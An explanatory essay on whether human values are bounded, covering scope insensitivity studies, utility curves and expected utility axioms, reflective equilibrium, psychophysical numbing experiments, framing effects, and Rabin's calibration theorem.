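# Bounded human values: what people's choices show and what people would endorse on reflection

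## What does it mean for values to be bounded, and for a person to endorse that on reflection?

In ethics and decision theory, a person has bounded values when there is a limit to how much any quantity of a good can matter to them. Someone with bounded values about saving lives may care a great deal about the first hundred people and nearly as much about the next hundred, but no number of people counts for more than some fixed amount. People often choose as if their values were bounded. They pay little more to save many than to save few, and they tend to prefer a certain rescue to a gamble that would save more people on average. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether these choices reflect errors of arithmetic and imagination that careful thought would correct, or part of what people actually value.

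*Scope Insensitivity*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a survey that asked people in four states of the American West what they would pay to protect their states' wilderness areas. They said they would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 areas than to protect one. The essay reports the same pattern for saving birds from drowning in oil ponds. Its title is the usual name for a response that hardly changes with the number of lives or goods at stake. If the payments measure value, each of the other 56 areas adds, on average, half a percent of what the first one is worth.

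*On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists ways in which people's attitudes can go wrong by their own standards, and several could make the resident's answer a mistake. She might have a fact wrong, such as believing that her money could never be enough for 57 areas. She might have pictured one valley and based her payment on that image. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a man who is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, but would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Or she might be inconsistent, believing that every area is worth as much as any other and that her payment should follow their worth, but giving an answer that fits neither belief. But suppose she has made none of these errors. She knows the numbers, has pictured all 57 areas, and says that she wanted some wild country to survive and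 that more of it adds little. It is then hard to say what she has got wrong.

### Three curves for lives saved

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

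The value of saving n lives is linear if it doubles whenever n doubles, as with u(n) = n. It is concave if each further life adds less than the one before, as with u(n) = ln(1+n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is bounded if no number of lives can take it past a ceiling, as with u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/K). The ceiling here is 1, and K sets how fast value approaches it. At n = K, value is about 63% of the ceiling.

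| Lives saved | Linear: n | Concave: ln(1+n) | Bounded: 1 − exp(−n/K), K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 1, to hundreds of decimal places |

The second and third curves are easy to confuse because both flatten, but only the bounded curve has an upper limit. Each tenfold increase in lives adds about 2.3 to the logarithm, however many lives there are already, so it eventually passes any number. It passes 20 at about 485 million lives, while the bounded curve never passes 1.

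On all three curves, more lives are better. But the curves rank gambles differently, because that ranking depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which two sets of utilities both rank "dry and unburdened" first, "dry with an umbrella" second and "wet" third, but taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility under one set and leaving it at home has the higher expected utility under the other.

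### One gamble

Suppose a rescue service can either save 900 people for certain or try a riskier plan with a 50% chance of saving 2,000 and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The linear valuer compares 900 with 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 and chooses the riskier plan. The bounded valuer with K = 1,000 compares 1 − exp(−0.9) = 0.593 with 0.5 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 0.432 and chooses to save the 900. She is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount of a good to a gamble whose average amount is higher. Daniel Bernoulli discussed a bet with the same proportions in 1738, 9,000 ducats for certain against an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, and thought the gamble was sensible for a rich man but foolish for a pauper.

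The logarithmic valuer also chooses the safe option, which she values at 6.80 against 3.80 for the gamble, so this choice alone cannot distinguish a value curve with a ceiling from one that flattens but keeps rising. A bigger prize can distinguish them. The bounded valuer values an even chance of any prize at 0.5 at most, which is less than the 0.593 she assigns to the 900, so she would refuse the gamble even if the prize were the rescue of everyone alive. The logarithmic valuer switches to the gamble once the prize passes 811,800 lives.

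People have found both results hard to accept. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann. He pointed out that if utility is unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would make the gamble better than the certainty of a long and happy life. He took this as a reason to think utility is bounded. On the other side, Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that "timid" views, which refuse some long shots however large the prize, tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion.

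A person whose values have a ceiling can still be less cautious than someone whose values have none. Economists measure risk aversion at a point on a curve by −u″/u′, the rate at which the slope is falling divided by the slope itself. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) notes that this quantity stays constant along an exponential curve and shrinks along a logarithmic one. For the bounded curve here it is always 1/K, or 0.001. For the logarithm it is 1/(1+n), which starts at 1 and falls below 0.001 only after 999 lives. At small numbers, the logarithmic valuer is therefore much more cautious. She would swap the gamble for 44 certain lives, while the bounded valuer would want at least 567.

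The bounded curve also produces scope insensitivity. With K = 1,000, saving 5,000 people has a utility of 0.993 and saving 50,000 has a utility of almost exactly 1, so someone who pays in proportion to utility will pay less than 1% more for a rescue ten times as large. As in the gamble, lives beyond the first few thousand add almost no utility, so they don't justify paying much more or taking a much bigger risk. The insensitivity almost disappears at small numbers, where saving 20 lives has 1.99 times the utility of saving 10.

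A person can behave as the curve predicts without valuing lives that way. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes a case that critics of expected utility theory use. Two people both insist that each extra pound is worth as much to them as the last, but one accepts an even bet of £100 because she enjoys gambling, and the other refuses it because she detests gambling. Similarly, someone could hold that 2,000 lives matter exactly twice as much as 1,000 and still refuse to gamble with them. Expected utility theory can represent her refusal only through the shape of the curve, so it represents her dislike of gambling in the same way as the view that each additional life matters less.

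### What consistency requires

By the usual standard of rationality in economics, neither the linear nor the bounded valuer is making an error. That standard comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. A lottery here is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. In plain words, the main axioms are these:

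- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both options carry the same added chance of the same third outcome.

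Stefánsson also lists a condition that authors often leave out: only the final probabilities matter, not the number of chance steps that lead to them.

Independence is the most important axiom here, because it allows a person to value each outcome separately and then add up. Suppose the rescue service has only a 10% chance of reaching the scene. Someone who preferred 900 certain lives to an even chance of 2,000 must now prefer a 10% chance of 900 to a 5% chance of 2,000, since in the other 90% of cases nobody survives under either plan. Both the bounded and the linear valuer obey the axiom. The bounded valuer still prefers the chance of saving 900 (0.059 against 0.043), and the linear valuer still prefers the chance of saving 2,000 (100 expected lives saved against 90).

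Many people make choices that conflict with expected utility theory. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this in 1953. In Stefánsson's version, people tend to prefer a certain £2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second pair offers the same options as the first, but with only a 34% chance of getting to play, so no utility function of any shape fits both preferences. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, gave the same answers, then decided he had made a mistake and changed them to be consistent. Some philosophers think he had no need to, because they regard the original answers as rational.

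The axioms do not determine which utility curve a person should have. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, notes that the theory implies that a rational person acts on one of many consistent orderings, but does not determine which one. The theorem leaves the units of utility arbitrary, so the ceiling of 1 could as well be 100. But changing the units cannot remove a ceiling or create one, and whether there is a ceiling depends on the person's preferences.

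### Revealed and considered preference

Economists commonly treat a person's revealed preferences, meaning those inferred from what she actually chooses, as a guide to her interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that they can be a bad guide, because choices mix what people want with inattention, passivity and error. At four companies, when new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The default is unlikely to have changed how much so many people wanted to save.

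A considered preference is the one a person would endorse after adequate information and reflection. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes the view of the economist John Harsanyi, who required that the person know the relevant evidence, weigh every relevant aspect with care, and be in a fit state of mind to decide. The same review objects that nobody has a good way to measure what people would prefer under conditions that do not exist. More fundamentally, Sugden thinks that when a person chooses differently under different descriptions of the same options, it is a mistake to ask which choice is her true preference and which is the bias. If he is right, reflection will sometimes have to create a preference that did not exist before.

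Philosophers have proposed several procedures for turning actual attitudes into considered ones. One is extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The most familiar in ethics is the search for reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in 1955, saying that people amend a rule if it yields an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. John Rawls brought it into ethics in 1971. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) describe the method in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her moral judgments and drops those she holds without confidence, in ignorance, in the heat of emotion or out of self-interest. She then looks for principles that would explain the rest, and where a principle and a judgment clash she revises one or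 the other, until her principles, judgments and other beliefs fit together. Someone thinking about the rescue might be sure that she would save the 900, and equally sure that every life counts the same. If she takes the second conviction to mean that value is linear, and she has no separate objection to risk, she has to revise one of the two. She could give up her choice to save the 900 for certain, or she could decide that counting everyone the same forbids favouring one person over another but does not settle how much a total of 2,000 is worth. Kauppinen and Hirvelä stress that the end point depends on where a person starts and what she chooses to revise, so two people may both follow the method faithfully and still disagree.

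### Four combinations

A person's values may therefore be bounded or unbounded in her behaviour, and bounded or unbounded on reflection.

| | Bounded on reflection | Unbounded on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded in behaviour** | Pays about the same for one wilderness area as for 57, and stands by it | Pays about the same, and comes to see this as an error |
| **Unbounded in behaviour** | Multiplies by the numbers in every choice she meets, but accepts a ceiling somewhere beyond them | Multiplies by the numbers, and endorses doing so at any scale |

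In his essay *On caring*, the AI researcher Nate Soares describes a move from the top left of this table to the top right. Daniel, a student in the essay, would normally walk past someone collecting money for birds caught in an oil spill. This time he asks what one bird is worth to him, and settles on $3 or three minutes spent washing it. Then he multiplies by the thousands of birds in the spill, and concludes that together they are worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him. His feelings have not grown, but he has stopped treating them as a measure of what he values.

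The bottom row needs care because no finite set of choices can show that a person has no ceiling. Her choices can show only that her curve has not begun to flatten at the numbers she has faced. With K = 10 billion, the bounded valuer takes the rescue gamble just as the linear valuer does, and nobody could tell the two apart in any charitable decision she is likely to make. The essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a bound of roughly this kind, on the grounds that imagined utopias seem to approach a best possible state instead of improving forever. It places the ceiling above anything hoped for even in very good futures and does not use it for real decisions. A commenter replied that a bound at some practical figure looks like scope insensitivity, while a bound far out of reach makes no practical difference.

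The commenter's dilemma matters most for the top left of the table, where behaviour and reflection seem to agree, because people who endorse some limit on how much numbers matter may not endorse the limit that their choices show. A person may choose as if K were 1,000 but, after thinking it over, endorse a K of 10 billion. Both values of K are bounded, but a different rescue plan is better under each. The two plans are almost equally good at K = 5,000, and the gamble is better at any higher K. Reflection could also lower the bound. For example, a donor who multiplies out of habit may find that she does not believe in it.

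## How do people respond to large numbers and to risk?

Researchers usually test for scope insensitivity by asking separate groups of people the same question with different numbers. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups how much a household would pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The mean answers, which Yudkowsky reports in *Scope Insensitivity*, were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

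The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route, and even 200,000 was about 2%. To someone who went by the share, all three losses would have seemed small, though the largest was a hundred times the smallest. Exxon paid for the survey while preparing for litigation over the spill. Evidence that people's answers to such surveys don't depend on quantity suited its case, although Desvousges had expected the answers to rise with the number of birds.

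One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people have limited incomes, so each further dollar is harder to give up and nobody could keep paying in proportion to the number of birds. This would explain payments that rise more slowly than the number of birds, but it poorly explains payments that hardly rise at all, especially when half the respondents offered $25 or less.

People respond somewhat to numbers when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water that the essay attributes to Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, the stated risk rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Willingness to pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, or roughly $4 more for each tenfold rise in risk. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, however, found no effect when they varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten.

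People sometimes give less when more children need help. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same either way, so a donation to the group would do more good. But people gave far more to the single child and reported more distress about that child's illness (recounted in Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, *Compassion Fade*, 2014).

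Västfjäll and colleagues found that Swedish students offered less to help two children than to help one. Asked how much of 70 kronor they would give, students offered an average of 37.7 for one hungry child but 26.3 for two. When other students gave real money they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. A ceiling on value can't explain this, because helping two children is worth more than helping one on the bounded curve, as it is on the linear and concave curves. Someone who gives less for two is not acting on any of them.

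### The same rescue in a larger disaster

Other experiments keep the number of lives saved fixed and vary how many people are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, suspected that saving a given number of people would seem less valuable in a larger tragedy, just as a lamp that brightens a dark room makes no visible difference in sunlight. They called this hypothesized effect psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli.

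In their first study, 54 students judged two programmes that would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each programme with an unrelated plan to improve roads or create jobs, on a scale where 6 meant a strong preference for helping the refugees and −6 a strong preference for the other plan. The programme for the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the larger camp −0.20. When asked at the end to compare the two camps directly, 44% of the students thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% favoured the larger one.

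In the second study, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. This time they rated each camp by itself. They rated the benefit 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they would have sent the plane to a small camp 93% of the time but to a large one only 59% of the time. The analysis left out the 17% of students who believed the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps, since that belief gave them an ordinary reason to prefer those camps.

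The third study asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds demanded more lives when the disease was more common. They required a median of 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, 60,000 for one that killed 160,000, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same figure for every disease. Their median was 100, so they were willing to pay far more per life than the first group.

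Only part of this has held up. In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both repeats of the second study found numbing again, but all three repeats of the first found the opposite, a preference for saving the 4,500 in the larger camp. In those three, camp size accounted for between 6% and 21% of the relevant variation in the answers, compared with 14% in the original study, which had only 54 participants.

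The two results may differ because of the method of comparison, which Ziano and colleagues list as a possible cause. People who judge an aid programme by itself seem to rate it lower when it reaches only a small part of the need. When they compare it with a road scheme, a larger camp may instead make the refugee crisis seem more urgent. Whatever the reason, a curve that depends only on the number of lives saved predicts neither result, because that number never changed.

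### A brain-imaging study

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, measured both what people would spend and how their brains responded. The 25 participants, all living in the UK, first imagined that they were a government minister with up to £100,000 available for each of 12 flood-protection projects. The instructions told them not to spend money unnecessarily, because it could also go to other worthy causes. Six projects were in the UK, and these are some of the average allocations:

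| Lives saved in the UK | Allocation per life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | about £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

Saving five people instead of one raised the total by only 13%. Across all the projects, each tenfold increase in lives added about £13,800. The £100,000 limit must have reduced what people gave for the largest groups, since anyone who gave more than about £9 for one life could not give the same amount per life for 10,812 lives. But the limit can't explain why the amount per life fell so steeply at the start of the table, because no more than three of the 25 participants gave the maximum for one, five or 32 lives.

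The participants then lay in a scanner and read 200 short headlines about real events, each giving the number of people in danger, the country and the cause. After two seconds the screen showed whether the people had lived or died. Another 100 items put the participants' own lottery credits at risk, and the credits could win them one of two £50 prizes. When more credits were at stake, activity rose in visual areas and in part of the prefrontal cortex. When more British lives were at stake, activity didn't rise anywhere in the brain, and it fell in many places, including the right temporoparietal junction, which helps people think about other people's minds.

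For lives abroad, the response in many regions was low for one person, higher for between 2 and 500, and low again above 500. This pattern is weaker evidence than the fall for British lives because the researchers tested for it after seeing signs of it in their data, although earlier work had also proposed it.

In three brain regions associated with feeling other people's pain, the difference between the response to "dead" and the response to "alive" grew with the number of victims, which suggests that the brain doesn't simply stop registering deaths as they multiply. But brain responses to British lives at risk weakened as the number of lives grew, while the total amount of money people allocated rose. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that weaker responses reduce the amount allocated per life and that other processes partly compensate when people set a budget, but they did not test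 this explanation.

A sample of 25 people can reveal large average effects in a scanner, but the researchers say it is too small to study differences between individuals. They also advise caution about the spending results until larger studies replicate them. The participants were aged 20 to 37 and mostly left-leaning, and the money they allocated was imaginary. Activity in a brain region is also an uncertain measure of value, since a headline about one person may be easier to picture than one about 5,000.

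### Choices under risk

The best-known experiments on risk show that people give extra weight to certainty and that their choices depend on wording. Maurice Allais's original test offered two choices, with sums in French francs. The first was between 100 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

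As in Stefánsson's version with pounds, the two choices differ only in that, in one of them, both options include an extra 89% chance of 100 million, so the usual answers break the independence axiom. People seem to care more about a 1% risk of winning nothing when the alternative is a certain win than when they will probably win nothing anyway.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the "Asian disease" problem in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

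| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, and every option saves 200 people on average. But most people were risk-averse when they read about lives saved and risk-seeking when they read about deaths.

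Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk, explains the switch by diminishing sensitivity. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost feels smaller than the one before. Suppose a change feels as large as the square root of the number of people involved. Saving 200 people for certain then feels like a gain of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 feels like a gain of 8.2, so the certain option seems better. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad.

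The same calculation applies to the rescue service that could save 900 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 2,000. If exactly 2,000 people are in danger, the service prefers the certain rescue when it counts the people saved (a value of 30 against 22.4) and the gamble when it counts the dead (a loss of 22.4 against 33.2). If a person would switch in this way, her preference for saving the 900 does not show that she puts a ceiling on the value of lives.

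The effect also depends on the size of the group. In experiments by X. T. Wang and collaborators, the wording changed people's choices when 600 or 6,000 people were in danger, but not when 6 or 60 were (cited in Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012, *The Risks We Dread*). Wang attributes this to people thinking of a small group as one that should live or die together.

### Why responses flatten

Psychologists have proposed several causes, and they have different implications for whether the flattening is a mistake.

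One explanation is that people value a typical case instead of the total. Someone asked about 200,000 birds pictures a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and her feelings about that image mostly determine what she offers. People in all three groups picture much the same bird, so they offer much the same amount. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed this account, which Yudkowsky's essay calls valuation by prototype. If it is correct, the flat payments come from an error, at least for people who meant to value the whole rescue. They left out the number of birds, which they would have considered relevant.

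Donors may also be buying moral satisfaction. They pay until they feel they have done their part, and how much that takes depends more on their temperament and income than on the number of birds. This need not be an error, because a person can knowingly pay for that feeling. But then her payment measures what the feeling is worth to her and is poor evidence of how she values birds. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky thought both causes were probably at work and noted that they are hard to separate experimentally. The satisfaction of giving up one's own money can't fully explain the pattern, since the imaginary ministers in the 2026 study were spending a government's budget and their allocations flattened too.

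A number of lives is also hard to judge by itself. Stephan Dickert and his colleagues, in a 2015 paper also called *Scope Insensitivity*, point out that few people have any sense of whether saving 80 people is a lot, but saving 80% of the people in danger is clearly good. People therefore judge by the proportion. This explanation predicts that they will pay more attention to numbers in joint evaluation, where they see the options side by side, than in separate evaluation, where they judge each one alone.

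Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found such a difference when they gave the students in their third study a second task. The students now saw all three treatments together, one saving 10,000 of 15,000 people, one saving 15,000 of 160,000 and one saving 20,000 of 290,000. A majority ranked them by the number saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion. The second task also stated how many lives each treatment would save, so the side-by-side layout may not fully explain the difference. The same paper describes research in which people judged the size of wars. A war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large when the researchers gave the total, but nearly ten times as large when they gave deaths per day.

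People are sometimes insensitive to a number because it means little to them by itself. Their answer then looks like an error, because it changes once they have something to compare the number with. But some people prefer to help a higher proportion even when they can see both numbers. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people in Vienna how a charity should distribute money in a famine, and most favoured a rule under which aid rises linearly with the number of people in need. Most of the same people then chose to feed 102 of 115 starving people rather than 105 of 247. This meant feeding only three fewer people, so the choice is weak evidence of what they would do if the difference were large. But it shows that people can endorse linear value as a rule and depart from it in the next question.

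Feelings also have a limited range. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not make his feelings grow to match a hundred million deaths. Västfjäll and colleagues think feelings about people in need can begin to weaken with the second person. They measured activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, as a sign of positive feeling, while 107 students decided how much to give to one, two or eight children. Both muscle activity and donations were highest for one child. In another experiment, describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline, so the number of children cannot have been the only cause.

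Nobody is mistaken merely because she can't feel a thousand times sadder about a thousand deaths than about one, and this evidence does not show that the limit on feeling is an adaptation. She is mistaken if she believes that the thousand people matter equally but still lets the strength of her feeling decide how much to do for them. Persuading someone who does not share that belief would take a different argument, which the experiments on feeling do not supply.

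Galesic and Garcia-Retamero propose that fear rises with the number of deaths only up to about the size of a person's social circle. In their first experiment, they told Spanish students that an unknown disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. On a scale from 0 to 10, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The pattern held for factory accidents and earthquakes, although those two experiments had only 30 participants each. People could tell the numbers apart, since they said they would be more upset to lose 1,000 euros than 100. Other participants said that about 100 deaths would make them as frightened as they could be, and the median size of their social circles was 77.

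Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest an evolutionary explanation for the flattening. For most of human history, losing the hundred or so people one knew could have meant dying alone, and the next thousand deaths would have added little to that danger. In another of their experiments, German students were more afraid of 100 deaths than of 10 when the victims were in Germany, but about equally afraid when the victims were in Egypt, as the explanation predicts. However, the size of a person's own circle was only weakly related to the number of deaths that frightened them most. The researchers also allow that a hundred people may be what comes to mind when someone imagines a large group. If the evolutionary explanation is right, the flattening evolved to protect oneself and one's own community, which is no reason to think that strangers' deaths stop mattering after the first hundred.

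Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara offer an explanation of why responses flatten as death tolls rise, without assuming a built-in curve. Olivola writes in the British Academy Review (2010) that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, and that its impact depends on its rank among them. Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters, of which 60 killed fewer than 10 people, 90 killed fewer than 100 and 99 killed fewer than 1,000. A toll of 100 ranks 30 places above a toll of 10, but a toll of 1,000 ranks only 9 places above a toll of 100. This person's responses flatten because small disasters are more common than huge ones.

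If this is right, people who hear of large disasters more often should distinguish better between large tolls. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity to additional deaths fell more sharply as tolls rose in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where disasters with many deaths are more common. The Americans and Japanese were also more willing to gamble with lives. For example, they were more likely to prefer an even chance of 40 deaths or none to 20 certain deaths. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed people's willingness to take risks by changing the death tolls they saw.

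People seem to judge money and time by rank too, so judging by rank is neither an error nor an adaptation specific to danger. But it does make the resulting curve harder to treat as a person's settled values. Two people with the same moral views could respond differently to an earthquake because they had followed different news, and the same person's responses could change after a year of worse disasters.

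## Can a bounded utility function describe what people do?

People who offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 are not making a mistake if they put a ceiling on the value of saving birds. One way to test this explanation is to work out which ceiling would produce their offers, and then what else a person with that ceiling would have to choose.

Suppose one person gave the average answers from the oil-pond survey, $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. Suppose also that her utility from n birds is 1 − exp(−n/K) and that she would pay in proportion to utility. At 200,000 birds she has reached the ceiling, so the ceiling is worth $88 to her, and 2,000 birds take her 80/88, or 91%, of the way there. That makes exp(−2,000/K) equal to 1/11, so K is 2,000/ln 11, or about 834 birds.

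This person would prefer saving 2,000 birds for certain, which has a utility of 0.909, to a 90% chance of saving any number, which has a utility of at most 0.9. She would also rather save 600 for certain than take a 50% chance of saving all 8.5 million on the migration route, and rather save 4,000 for certain than take a 99% chance of saving them all. A wildlife officer would be unlikely to defend that last choice, which gives up an almost certain rescue of the whole migration to avoid a 1% risk of saving none. The survey asked about payments, not gambles, so perhaps a few respondents would stand by it. But anyone who rejects it can't also say that this curve shows how much birds matter to her.

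The curve also has the wrong shape. It rises almost entirely below 20,000 birds, so it predicts $88 for 20,000, but the average for that group was $78. Another team gave people the same questionnaire and had them think aloud. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) reports that the median payments in that survey were $25, $30 and $50. A bounded curve that fits the $25 and the $50 predicts $50 for the middle group too. Each of these groups had only about 30 people, so the medians are rough, but in both surveys people paid more for the largest number of birds than for 20,000, and the bounded curve is already flat by 20,000.

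The payments also don't show that there is a ceiling. The curve n^0.0207 gives the same ratio between $80 and $88 and rises without limit. Someone with this curve would give up saving 2,000 birds for certain in exchange for a 90% chance of saving more than about 325,000. But she would refuse a 50% chance of saving any number below about 700 quadrillion. Her choices are not much easier to agree with than those of someone with a ceiling, because any curve this flat implies extreme caution.

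### The world's total

In the fitted curve, n is the number of birds one programme saves. A person might instead care about the total number of birds or people in the world, and think each additional one matters a little less. This is a more natural way to value lives, but it doesn't produce flat payments.

Suppose a person values the world's population at its square root, and 8 billion people will be alive if she does nothing. Saving 2,000 people raises the square root by 0.01118. Saving 200,000 raises it by 1.11803, which is 99.9994 times as much, because the slope of the curve hardly changes over such a small range.

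A square root grows very slowly at such large numbers, as one reader objected in an online discussion of this argument. Each extra life adds less than 0.000006. But each of the 200,000 lives adds almost exactly the same amount, so the larger rescue is still worth almost exactly 100 times the smaller one. A ceiling barely changes this ratio, which is 99.999 on the bounded curve with K = 10 billion.

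A utility curve over the world's population would have to flatten within a few thousand lives of today's total to make 200,000 lives worth only 1.1 times as much as 2,000. If it flattened that fast starting from a population of zero, with K = 834, an extra life would have stopped mattering long before the population reached one million.

The result is similar for the birds, even if a person cares only about the 8.5 million on that migration route. If the value she places on them is proportional to the square root of their number, losing 200,000 is about 100.6 times as bad as losing 2,000. The ratio is slightly above 100 because each loss makes the next one matter more. The result could differ if the curve had a sharp bend, such as at a number below which a species would die out, but losing 2% of the birds on the route probably wouldn't bring them close to such a point. Diminishing value of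 the world's total therefore can't explain the flat payments.

### What could make payments flat

A donor may care about what she achieves. Then n counts only the birds she saves, so it starts at zero when she pays for a rescue, and the fitted curve can apply. But she needs a rule for when to restart the count. If n returns to zero with each appeal, she would pay $80 for each of 100 appeals that save 2,000 birds, or $8,000 in all, but only $88 for a single appeal that saves all 200,000. If n never returns to zero, she would stop paying for rescues once she had spent $88 in her lifetime.

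A household with a fixed charity budget could make the same payments even if it put no ceiling on the value of saving birds. Suppose it sets aside $80 a year for causes like this and thinks that saving a bird is worth at least 4 cents. It would spend the whole $80 to save 2,000 birds and could offer no more to save 200,000. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, include this among 13 explanations for flat payments. They note that much of a household's spending is fixed in the short run, so only a small part of its income may be available for the environment. If this household values each additional bird equally, it would much prefer a 90% chance of saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000 for certain. The person with K = 834 would make similar payments but choose to save the 2,000 for certain.

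Other people may be working out their fair share. If they think every household should help pay for the nets, what they owe depends on the cost of the nets and the number of households, and they can infer little about either from the number of birds.

People may also respond to the proportion of a local problem that a programme solves, which the questionnaire stated alongside the number of birds. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found payments started at about $47 and rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved. Someone who answered this way would pay about a third more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, with most of the increase coming above 20,000. This fits the data better than the bounded curve does, although even the trimmed averages did not rise at every step.

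Of these four explanations, only concern for her own contribution involves a ceiling on value, and that ceiling applies to the value of her part in the rescue. She could still think that the birds' survival matters in proportion to their number.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Economists have met a similar problem with money. They usually explain risk aversion by saying that an extra dollar matters less to a person the richer she is. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this can't be why people refuse small bets. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the consequences for a person who maximizes expected utility and whose utility curve for wealth is concave. These are some of them:

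| If, at every level of wealth, she refuses an even chance to | she must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $11 | lose $100 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

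Many people would refuse the bets on the left, but almost everyone would risk $1,000 on a coin toss that could win them a billion.

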